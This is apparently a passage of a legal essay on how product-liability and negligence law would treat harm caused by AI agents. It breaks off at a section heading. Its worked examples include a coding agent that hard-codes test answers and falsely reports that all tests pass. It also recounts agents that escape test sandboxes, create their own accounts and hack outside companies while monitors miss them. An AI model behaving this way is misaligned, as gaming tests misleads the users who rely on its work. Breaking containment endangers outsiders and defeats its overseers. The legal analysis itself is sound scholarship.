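Design defect law doesn't require the maker to have wanted the danger. A kettle whose lid falls open can be defective even though nobody intended it to. The court asks whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, and a design can be dangerous because of something its designer failed to notice. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that courts should trace a system's behaviour to the human choices that shaped it. A court would examine what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safety measures its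 makers had built in, and use the answers as evidence about the people responsible.

That deals with intention, but tracing the cause is harder. In cases about toxic chemicals, courts distinguish between general causation (the substance can cause the disease) and specific causation (it caused this plaintiff's disease). Anthropic's experiment is good evidence of general causation. It shows that training on hackable environments can make a model attack outsiders, but not that any particular environment led Claude to break into any particular company. A plaintiff would need an expert to establish that link, probably by retraining or rerunning a model with the suspect environments removed. Only the developer could easily do this, and it would be expensive.

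The plaintiff could avoid some of this difficulty by criticising the lack of a safeguard instead of the reward. It is easier to show that a reviewing program would have blocked a command than to show why the model issued it.

Wang and Huang's theorem implies that some distortion remains in every model trained on a limited evaluation. If so, gaming alone can't make a design defective, or every such model would be defective. The plaintiff has to show that this model gamed its tasks more often, or more dangerously, than a reasonably designed one would have.

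The reply therefore works best when the developer's own records show that it rewarded a common habit, such as faking test results. It works less well for conduct that nobody had seen before. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that unpredictable behaviour is hard to fit within the legal idea of foreseeability, and hundreds of agents organising an attack through a software store would be harder to fit than most.

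### One coding agent under the two tests

Suppose a company that makes heating boilers buys a coding agent from a developer and uses it to repair the program that shuts a boiler off when it overheats. The company has an automatic test that feeds the program ten temperatures and checks its response to each. The agent doesn't find the fault. Instead, it adds code that checks for those ten temperatures and returns the expected responses, and it reports that all tests pass. The company ships the boiler, which fails to shut off at a temperature the test didn't include and scalds a tenant.

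Under the consumer expectations test, the tenant can argue that an ordinary user who asks a coding agent for a repair and reads that the tests pass expects the repair to work. Such a user doesn't expect the agent to have memorised the answers. But the tenant had no expectations about the agent, so the court would probably look at what the boiler company's programmers expected.

The developer has a possible defense, because professional programmers may know that coding agents sometimes do this, especially since the AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested for cheating sometimes attempted it. A warning from the developer would lower customers' expectations further. The more widespread gaming becomes, the harder it is for a victim to call it unexpected. Some courts also restrict this test to products that ordinary people understand from experience. In *Soule v. General Motors*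 (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that jurors should not use it where the safety of a design is a matter for experts. A developer would argue that training a language model is a matter for experts.

The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. As an invented example, suppose the agent games one task in 1,000, and one gamed task in 5,000 leads to an injury costing $500,000. The expected harm is $500,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 10 cents per task. A second model that reviews the agent's work would cost 2 cents per task and catch half of the gaming, which would prevent 5 cents of harm. On these figures, the agent is defective without the reviewer.

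If the reviewer also blocks legitimate shortcuts, and customers lose 6 cents per task in wasted work, the safer design costs 8 cents to prevent 5 cents of harm, and the original design passes the test. OpenAI's point that users often want an agent to find shortcuts therefore matters under this test. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides would argue over the same quantities. The real figures and the possible safer designs are still in dispute.

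The same agent can pass one test and fail the other. If gaming surprises users but no developer knows how to reduce it at a tolerable cost, the agent fails the consumer expectations test and passes the risk-utility test. If every programmer knows about the gaming and a cheap check would have caught it, the agent may pass the first test and fail the second. The tenant would therefore want to sue in a state whose test favors the claim.

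California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who relies on the risk-utility test only has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This would help the tenant considerably, since the developer holds the training records. According to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most courts elsewhere use some version of the risk-utility test, but few strictly require the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design.

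### Whether a model is a product

Neither test applies unless the agent is a product. American courts traditionally held that software was not a product because it was intangible. Berbari and Laws point out in *From Code to Courtroom* that some state statutes also require a product to be tangible. Tennessee defines a product as a "tangible object or goods", and Ohio requires "tangible personal property". A tenant scalded in Ohio might lose the design claim against the agent's developer solely because the agent is intangible, though the boiler is plainly a product and its maker could still be liable.

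*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an important American ruling on AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had become attached to a character on the company's app, which lets users talk to fictional chatbots, and he died by suicide after the character urged him to "come home". The company argued that its app was a service and that product liability law does not cover ideas. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case.

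She considered the app a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the app's failure to check users' ages and its lack of a way to exclude indecent content, but not over what the character said.

This distinction between design and content would probably help the scalded tenant. The agent's report that all tests passed is a statement, which a developer would call content, but the code caused the tenant's injury. An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, supports the tenant. People who fell badly ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the guide's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.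 The court also said, without deciding the point, that software that fails to yield its intended result might be treated like the charts. Code that controls a boiler is also used as a tool, so it is closer to the charts than to the mushroom guide.

The developer would have a better argument that a tendency to fake test results is not a "feature". An age check is a distinct part of an app that a company can add or leave out, whereas this tendency is spread through the model's weights and nobody can locate it. *Garcia* did not decide whether a trained tendency counts as a design feature. A careful plaintiff would base the claim on things the developer can change, such as how it scores a training task or whether it uses a reviewing program.

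*Garcia* also has limited authority. Judge Conway decided only whether the claims could go ahead if the alleged facts were true, and no jury ever found the app defective. She refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. Other trial courts may follow her reasoning but are not bound by it.

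Later decisions have not settled whether software and AI are products. In November 2025 a federal court in Illinois, in *Beyer v. DraftKings*, said only that the question "must be treated thoughtfully". Courts hearing claims that social media addicts children have also split. A federal judge in California considered the platforms' features separately and treated several of them as products. A state judge in California ruled that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. A plaintiff can therefore win a case about design without proving that software is a product.

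Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act. The bill, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify them as products and let injured people sue in federal court. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, but its principles would not bind courts.

### Sharkey's argument for product liability

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to software, instead of asking whether it is tangible. The main consideration for her is whether the technology is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm. On this approach, ChatGPT is a product because everyone starts with the same model. An agent that a developer trained specially on one law firm's past work might be a service.

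Sharkey's test leads to a different result from Gabison and Xian's suggestion that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Under her test, the number of identical copies matters more than what each copy can do, so a coding agent sold to thousands of companies would be a product however independently it worked.

Sharkey supports her view with history. Until the early twentieth century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer for negligence, because cars had created dangers that the old rule did not fit. Strict liability followed when mass production left ordinary buyers unable to understand how factories worked. Sharkey sees AI as the next technology in this series. Training environments fit her account well, since no customer can inspect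 them.

She also argues that product liability forces information into the open. Drug companies keep studying their medicines after approval partly because patients can sue, and the lawsuits reveal dangers that regulators missed. The same could happen with gaming. Most of what anyone knows about the rise of cheating in training comes from developers that chose to publish it, but a court could order a developer to hand over its training records.

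When it is unclear whether something is a product or a service, she suggests placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most easily. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit a pedestrian, who claimed that the company's app had forced the driver to look away from the road. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the danger. By the same reasoning, the first candidate for liability in the boiler case is the agent's developer, which controls the training. But the boiler company could have tested an eleventh temperature, which a developer would say was cheaper than retraining a model.

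Sharkey's approach relies on scale, but scale doesn't separate products from everything else. A magazine reaches many readers in identical copies, yet courts have refused to treat its articles as products, as she notes. Judges who adopted her test would still need something like the *Garcia* distinction between a tool's design and its content. Faked code should count as a design problem, which would help a plaintiff, but a chatbot's bad advice might count as content.

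### Models that were never sold

Strict product liability covers only products that someone sells or otherwise distributes, which is a serious obstacle for the victims of the 2026 testing incidents. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as something "distributed commercially for use or consumption", and OpenAI had not distributed its research prototype.

A bystander can bring a product claim. In *Brookes*, the court let a pedestrian's product claim against Lyft go ahead even though the pedestrian had no contract with the company. But a product claim is harder to bring over a prototype that had not yet gone to market. If a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a cyclist, the cyclist would normally sue for negligence, because the carmaker has not yet sold the car.

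Product liability begins after release for a good reason. Sharkey explains that this pushes companies to test before release. If a developer also faced strict product liability for its tests, it might run fewer or less demanding ones. But that reasoning applies only if a test endangers no one except the company running it, so it doesn't justify making Hugging Face bear the cost of OpenAI's experiment.

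A hacked company could try to get around the rule by focusing on models that were on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, though the tested version lacked the safeguards customers receive. That difference might matter less for Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic says some partners have access to it without cyber safeguards. A court would have to decide whether the partners' version and the tested version were the same product in the relevant respects.

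It could also argue that giving a model to an outside tester is a form of distribution. The *Restatement* covers some transfers without a sale, including leases. When a developer gives a model to the AI Security Institute, the model leaves the developer's control and somebody else uses it. OpenAI's own test of its prototype involved no such transfer. Even when the institute does the testing, a court might regard the evaluation as part of making the product, not the start of its commercial distribution.

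If these arguments fail, a bystander who was hacked must rely on negligence or on the rules for unusually dangerous activities. The design defect view then covers only harm from models in commercial use, such as the scalded tenant's injury. A gamed safety test could also contribute to such a case by leading the developer to sell a defective model, but the plaintiff would sue over the model, not the test.

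### The suits against OpenAI

Several pending cases could decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The largest group is in San Francisco Superior Court, where Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the question was unresolved as of 1 December 2026.

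None of these plaintiffs complains of a gamed test, but one of their theories is similar. According to another commentary in the National Law Review, they allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", meaning it flatters users and agrees with them. Models can learn to flatter the same way they learn to fake test results, because training rewards answers that people rate highly. If Judge Schulman accepts that a trained tendency to flatter can be a design defect, it would be hard to explain why a trained tendency to cheat cannot be one. If he decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, California plaintiffs injured by a coding agent would face the same obstacle, unless an appeals court disagreed.

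The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in the same court, alleges negligence, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it) as well as design defect. The negligence claims could survive even if the judge rejects strict liability.

Some of the federal cases involve people who never used the product. In April 2026 seven families sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that the company gave the attacker a "dangerously defective" version of ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty people who were present filed further suits on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). In Florida, the family of a man killed at Florida State University has also alleged defective design. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing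 that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Those cases could clarify what an AI developer owes to bystanders, but unlike the boiler case, each involves a human attacker who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI can blame that person. When an agent fakes a repair that its user asked for in good faith, there is no criminal to blame, and the developer would have to defend the agent's own work.

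## The view that gaming is a malfunction

The tenant scalded by the boiler could avoid much of the argument over safer designs by claiming that the agent malfunctioned when it faked the repair. The developer sold it to repair programs, and it only made this one look repaired. On this view, the agent is more like the kettle that left the factory with a cracked handle than the one with a badly designed lid. The maker of the cracked kettle is liable however well it ran its factory, and the injured customer doesn't have to propose a better design.

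### The manufacturing defect rule and the malfunction doctrine

A plaintiff proves a manufacturing defect by comparing the unit that did the damage with the maker's plan for it. If the drawings specify a kettle handle five millimetres thick and the handle is only three, the kettle departs from its intended design. The plaintiff must also show that the thin handle caused the injury and that it was already thin when the kettle left the maker.

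Nobody can make that comparison if the accident destroys the product. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* deals with this problem, and most states have some version of its rule, known as the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if two conditions hold:

- The incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect.
- It did not result solely from something else, such as wear, a bad repair or misuse.

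In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck*, a New York Court of Appeals case, the plaintiffs blamed a house fire on their refrigerator. The fire had destroyed the wiring they suspected, so no expert could test it. They argued instead that a refrigerator that sets a house on fire has not performed as intended. New York had long allowed this kind of proof.

The doctrine still leaves a plaintiff with a lot to prove. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Property and Casualty Insurance Company v. Deere and Company et al* (2011), an insurer blamed a garage fire on a family's lawn tractor. Its experts ruled out every cause inside the tractor except the electrical system, but the roughly 30% of that system that survived showed no defect. A jury found for the insurer, but the court overturned the award of about $750,000. It held that jurors could reasonably trace the fire to the electrical system,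 but that nothing showed the fault was there when Deere sold the tractor, which had run well for more than four years, until a tune-up.

That gap would be easier to fill when the product is software. Weights don't wear out, and unless the boiler company trained the agent further, its copy is the same as the one the developer released. The tenant would have more trouble with other possible causes, such as the company's instructions to the agent or its test of only ten temperatures. Section 3 rules out the inference only if such causes are the whole explanation, though some states are stricter.

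### What a model's intended design is

A model has no close equivalent of a kettle's design drawings, because training produces its weights and no engineer specifies them one by one. A court that wanted to know whether the boiler agent departed from its intended design would have to decide what to compare it with.

A court could treat the trained weights that the developer decided to release as the intended design. Every customer's copy has those same weights, so the agent does not depart from the design, and the faked repair can only be a design defect.

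The training objective is a more promising choice for the tenant, but the phrase has two meanings. If it means the score, faking a pass may be exactly what the training rewarded, so again there is no departure. If it means the aim the score was supposed to capture, the faked repair departs from it. The developer's task instructions would be good evidence of that aim. For example, OpenAI's written instructions to its agent to recreate a software library without access to the original showed that copying was not the aim, even though the scoring then rewarded a copy.

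The developer's published statement of how the model should behave would help the tenant most. If the developer had told customers that its agent never writes code merely to satisfy a test, the ten memorised answers would plainly depart from that statement, and the tenant would have a manufacturing defect claim without needing any evidence about training.

Whether the agent that faked the repair has a manufacturing defect therefore depends on what the court treats as its intended design. There is a good argument against choosing the weights. A kettle maker can't defend a cracked handle by saying that its intended design is whatever leaves the factory, and a developer that points to its weights is making a similar argument.

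But a developer's published statement is a poor substitute for a design specification. An airbag's specification sets out when it should inflate, so an airbag that inflates under those conditions and still hurts a passenger has not departed from its design. A developer's statement tends to name only the result it wants, such as "do not fake test results", and not how the model is to achieve it. Every failure is then a departure, however careful the developer was and however hard the failure was to prevent. A developer that set ambitious safety goals for its model would be strictly liable whenever the model missed one, while plaintiffs would have much less basis for a claim against a developer that published no goals. This would discourage developers from publishing safety goals, and I expect courts would be wary of that.

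### Herbosch's argument about training data

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) treats poor training as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect, depending on how the product is defined. On a broad definition, the product includes the training process, so poor training is poor design. A narrow definition covers only the parameters and operations that turn an input into an output. Training data is then more like a material used in the factory, and a model trained on flawed data has a manufacturing defect, like a kettle made from bad steel. Herbosch thinks the right definition may depend on the case, for example on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

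He favours the manufacturing label largely for its economic effects. If developers paid for the harm their agents cause, they would have more reason to improve the agents, warn deployers and make the agents' decisions easier to explain. He makes exceptions where a deployer knowingly accepted the risk, and where a system brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

Herbosch focuses mainly on incorrect data but suggests extending the label to inadequate training in general, which could include flawed training environments. The label fits some cases well. The gap that let OpenAI's agent reach the original library departed from OpenAI's plan, much as bad steel departs from what was ordered. If a developer builds an environment exactly as planned but the plan scores the wrong thing, the flaw is in the plan and looks like a design defect.

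Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. I don't think this makes those environments part of the design, though a developer might argue that keeping them was a choice. A factory inspector who passes bad steel also makes a choice, but a kettle made from that steel still has a manufacturing defect.

The larger difficulty is that this is a proposal. Herbosch notes that no established case law treats training data this way, and he accepts that current law typically treats errors from a model's inherent imperfection as design defects.

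### Section 402A as a rule about failed performance

Another argument for the malfunction view rests on the history of section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, the 1965 rule that most states adopted. Lawyers widely assume that its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind, and the *Restatement (Third)* followed that assumption when it defined such a defect as a departure from the product's intended design. On a rival reading, section 402A was about failed performance, and it gave the public something like a seller's guarantee, even without a contract, that a product would not malfunction in ways that made it less safe than people ordinarily expect.

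Under this reading, a court wouldn't need to find an intended design. It would compare what the agent did with what its users could fairly expect, even if every other copy might have done the same. Section 3 keeps some of this approach. According to a commentary on the newer Restatement, *Restatement Third, Torts*, consumer expectations still matter in malfunction cases, and a plaintiff can win one without identifying the type of defect.

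The price is that warnings matter again, as they do under the consumer expectations test for designs.

An Idaho case about a medical device shows how this could hurt the tenant. Ms. Black blamed an electrical therapy pad for her injury, but the pad had been thrown away. She relied on her therapist's account and his long record of treating patients without burns, according to FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022), a case note. Idaho's version of the doctrine requires a malfunction and no evidence of any other reasonable cause. She lost, and Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a law firm comment, attributes this to the failure being a known risk of the product, which developers can now say of gaming too.

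### The car that runs a red light

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances, without detailed access to the car's data. Her example is about fault, but an inference of defect under section 3 works in much the same way.

Courts have already allowed something similar for software. After a series of Toyota cars accelerated without warning, a federal court in California let claims go ahead in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug (Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who used the doctrine to sue the maker of a surgical robot after his surgeons had to finish the operation with conventional instruments.

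Lior's comparison is strongest where the conduct is plainly wrong. Everyone knows a car should stop at a red light, and breaking into a stranger's server is about as clearly wrong as running one. Many shortcuts are less clearly wrong. An agent that finds an unexpected way to finish a task may be more like a car that takes an unusual route, and a jury couldn't tell from the route alone that anything was broken. The boiler agent's ten memorised answers are closer to running the red light, because no programmer would call them a repair.

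A developer could also object that the model is still there to examine. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff may use the malfunction doctrine when the product has survived. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, decided in August 2026, Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and made her crash. The unit that controlled them had recorded nothing. Her expert suggested taking it apart, but nobody did. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that she could not rely on the doctrine while the car was available to inspect. It was predicting how the Virgin Islands' highest court would rule. It also rejected her argument that the missing data was equivalent to a destroyed product.

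A model, unlike a car, isn't damaged in an accident, so it can still be tested afterward. The tenant would answer that Coates had the car, whereas here the developer has the weights. But if a judge ordered the developer to give the tenant's experts access, the reasoning in *Coates* suggests that the experts would have to test the model. They could rerun the agent on the boiler program and change what it sees, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. The doctrine would help the tenant most if the developer refused access or had deleted that version of the agent, because the tenant would then be in much the same position as the owners of the burnt refrigerator.

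### Identical copies and rare failures

Claude broke into outside systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That sounds like a factory's defect rate, which gives the malfunction view some intuitive appeal. If nearly every run goes well, the few bad ones look like departures from the norm.

The comparison is misleading because a run is a use of the model, not a separate unit, and all runs of a given model use the same weights. A kettle whose lid opens only when it is filled to the brim may fail in one pour out of thousands, but every kettle of that design would fail in the same conditions. All six runs had internet access left open by mistake, four of them involved one model attacking the same company, and the internal research model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. This looks like a shared tendency that appears under particular conditions,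 which is closer to a design defect.

The rate is also unreliable. It combines several models and many different tasks, and the review missed a fourth incident. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave when a customer uses it.

However, a product can have a manufacturing defect even if every copy is identical, because the test is whether the product departs from the plan. Rarity is only a common sign of such a departure. If a factory misreads a drawing and makes 10,000 kettles with thin handles, all 10,000 have a manufacturing defect. So even though every copy of the model shares the same weights, the answer still depends on what the plan was. The shared weights also help prove a defect, because courts accept similar accidents involving the same product as circumstantial evidence. Faked repairs at other companies that use the same agent would be strong evidence for the tenant.

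The companies that Claude broke into would face the same obstacle as in a design claim, because the manufacturing defect rule and section 3 also require a defect at the time of sale or distribution. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts create a similar doctrine within negligence, which has no such requirement.

### Whether developers would become insurers of every error

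Critics of this view usually object that it would make developers liable for everything their models get wrong. The Connecticut Supreme Court raised the same concern in a lawn tractor case, reasoning that manufacturers would in effect become insurers of their products if jurors could infer a defect from the accident alone. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

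Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds an economic objection to strict liability for AI companies in general. Many injured people already have health insurance. If a developer's liability insurer also covers their treatment, the public pays twice to insure against the same injury, because the developer raises its prices to cover its premiums. Strict liability could then leave people worse off overall unless it prevented enough injuries to offset the extra cost.

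These objections are serious if "malfunction" means any bad output, but they have less force against a rule limited to gaming. An agent that tries to repair the boiler program and fails has made the kind of error programmers also make. If it writes in the ten expected answers instead, it has done something a customer would not accept from a programmer. A court could treat only the second as a malfunction, so the developer would not be insuring ordinary mistakes.

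The line would sometimes be hard to draw. A clumsy repair that happens to work only at the tested temperatures could look much like a fake one, and the agent's written reasoning may not show which it was. Developers would also be liable for gaming they could not reasonably have prevented, and they would object to this. But the law already treats all manufacturing defects this way, including those in ordinary products such as kettles.

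*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes a milder rule, designed mainly for discrimination cases. When an advanced and opaque AI system makes consequential decisions about people, a court would presume a malfunction, and the developer or vendor would have to rebut it. If courts extended that presumption to the boiler case, the developer would have to explain the faked repair. The developer might escape liability by showing that the boiler company had told the agent to make the tests pass by any means.

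## The view that ordinary negligence law should decide

Hugging Face can't easily use a rule that depends on a sale, because OpenAI never sold the prototype that did most of the damage. Negligence law doesn't require a sale. A court would instead decide whether the people who ran the test took reasonable care to keep the model away from outsiders. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes the fullest case for this approach, pointing out that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Most scholars who write about AI liability want a stricter rule.

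### Why negligence suits the most capable models

Ramakrishnan's main reason for relying on negligence law is that the leading models are general-purpose. Much of the earlier writing on AI liability dealt with narrow systems, such as the software that drives a car, and a specialised rule can suit a machine that does one job. A general model can write code, answer medical questions and attempt a hacking test. It can also cause harm before anyone sells it, for example if a thief steals its weights or an AI agent working inside the company escapes. The duty to take reasonable care applies in all these situations.

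Negligence also lets a jury consider everything the developer did. On 27 June an automatic monitor at OpenAI raised an alert, and staff then advised that the run could continue. In a design-defect case, the court would have to decide whether the monitor was part of a product, and the staff's advice would not be part of any design. In a negligence case, the jury can weigh the monitor and the advice together, because how much human review reasonable care requires depends on how good the monitor is.

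Ramakrishnan's economic argument is that strict liability discourages developers from providing benefits they aren't paid for. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse, and everyone else loses a useful answer. If it must pay only when answering was unreasonable, it has less reason to refuse. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful AI. He answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to refuse that question, and that a subsidy precise enough to change its decision would be very hard to run.

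This argument is weaker for a model under test, because Ramakrishnan's examples are mostly services people want from a released model, and nobody wanted an agent to attack Hugging Face. Testing also has public benefits, but a stricter rule might make tests safer without making them much rarer.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster larger than it could pay for. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column shows the chance of disaster multiplied by the $5 billion the developer has to lose.

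| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, at a total of $60 million. If courts instead apply negligence and accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after a disaster. Its total cost is then $50 million, so it has a reason to choose the better programme.

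Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is too small. Even if courts required that programme, a developer that cared only about money would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. The public would want the comprehensive programme, which cuts the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. None of the 2026 incidents caused harm near this scale, and Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule deals adequately with it.

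Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence fails when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court then can't identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By that reasoning, a jury could find that OpenAI should not have restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, even if nobody could have found the next software flaw in advance.

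Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But nobody has settled what counts as reasonable AI safety practice, so early plaintiffs will have to prove what a careful laboratory would do before they can show that the defendant fell short.

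### What OpenAI's warnings made foreseeable

A company whose activity creates a risk of physical harm generally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. Hugging Face's loss was mostly stolen data and staff time, so duty would be the hardest part of its claim. If the agents had also wrecked some of its equipment, the dispute would be about breach and causation.

One guide to breach is the Learned Hand test, named after the American judge who devised it. As Herbosch (2025) summarises it in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, failing to take a precaution is negligent only if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a week's pause in hacking tests would have cost OpenAI $1 million. If the chance of an outside break-in that week was 1 in 1,000, only a threatened loss above $1 billion would justify the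 pause. At 1 in 100 the threshold falls to $100 million, and at 1 in 10 to $10 million. Each warning should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk, making the pause easier to justify.

The May signals were the weakest. What the internal team saw then made it foreseeable that agents would get around network limits, though perhaps not that they would attack a company. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a stranger's Hugging Face credential that it had found exposed online. OpenAI's report does not show that anyone noticed this at the time. If someone did, an attack on Hugging Face would have been much easier to foresee.

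By 27 June the danger was clearer. The alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which are open. The agents behind it had been told to exploit software and were now doing so outside their task. In the staff's defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A jury could still find that the staff should have stopped the run until they understood what was happening.

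The strongest evidence is from 5 July, when, according to OpenAI, responders found an account that agents had created for themselves and add-ons that let the agents run commands on Artifactory. The company therefore knew, when it restarted the tests two days later, that its agents could take over the system that separated them from the internet.

OpenAI has a serious defence. The agents that reached Hugging Face used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which the company could not have repaired in advance. Before the restart, it had also closed the routes it knew about, restricted the requests agents could make, and stopped giving new research jobs a login that many jobs had shared.

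But a careful tester plans for flaws it hasn't found. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could find a new flaw in Artifactory, and it could have cut them off from Artifactory or watched the software's outgoing traffic more closely. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, made a similar point in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. When safety depends entirely on the test environment holding, he said, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability". He spoke weeks before OpenAI published its chronology, and security companies have a commercial interest in calling break-ins preventable.

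OpenAI's other defence is that the leaders handling the July response had not understood what the message board meant. Even if the law treats the company as knowing what its staff knew, a jury must ask how a reasonable company would have understood that information. A prediction that agents in separate tests would organise themselves through a software store would have seemed strange. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This admission is weaker than it sounds, because courts are supposed to judge care without hindsight. But what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders by July, and poor internal communication can itself be a breach.

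Causation depends on which failure the plaintiff alleges. Stopping the run on 27 June might have changed little, since the July agents used a new flaw and built a new message board. The plaintiff could reply that an earlier shutdown might have produced a better-behaved model, because the prototype was still being trained while agents had the original message board and unauthorised internet access, but that effect would be hard to prove.

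The restart is easier to challenge, because agents in the restarted tests carried out the attack. The plaintiff would have to show that reasonable care required a longer delay or some precaution that would have worked. The obvious precaution is monitoring. The agents were online for three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems, and no alert exposed them until more than a week after that. OpenAI reported that the safeguards it uses for customers would have identified the incident as unsafe.

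Courts sometimes require less proof of causation once carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical cases in which courts award damages for a lost chance. If proper monitoring would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $1 million loss, the victim would receive $400,000.

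### What later testers can no longer call a surprise

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July changed the legal position of every other tester. Repeated incidents make it easier to argue that a break-in was foreseeable, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, and Anthropic and Meta had reported their own by 5 August. Anyone who now gives a capable model a hacking task should expect that it may attack an outsider and that a test environment they believe is closed may be open. They can easily check whether it is closed before a run.

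OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities. A university that runs such a model without monitoring it would find it hard to argue that only OpenAI's prototype was dangerous.

These disclosures can't be used against earlier conduct. Claude's break-ins happened before OpenAI's announcement, so a claim over them would depend on what Anthropic and Irregular knew or should have known when they ran the tests. The disclosures also don't make every later accident negligent. A tester that isolates its model and monitors it properly may still have an accident, and negligence law would not hold it liable.

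### California's ban on blaming the AI

The September suit against OpenAI cites California's Assembly Bill 316, now part of the state's civil code. The law rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously but leaves other defences open. A company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, according to Independent Tribune.

OpenAI could not argue that it owes nothing because the agents acted on their own, but it could presumably argue that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect the agents to find an unknown flaw. These arguments may be hard to separate in practice, because the same evidence of the agents' ingenuity would support both. A judge would have to tell the jury which use of that evidence is allowed.

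The statute may also remove a defence that developers weren't relying on. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine* when it pointed to its safety testing, and they can still make that argument in California.

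### The economic loss rule

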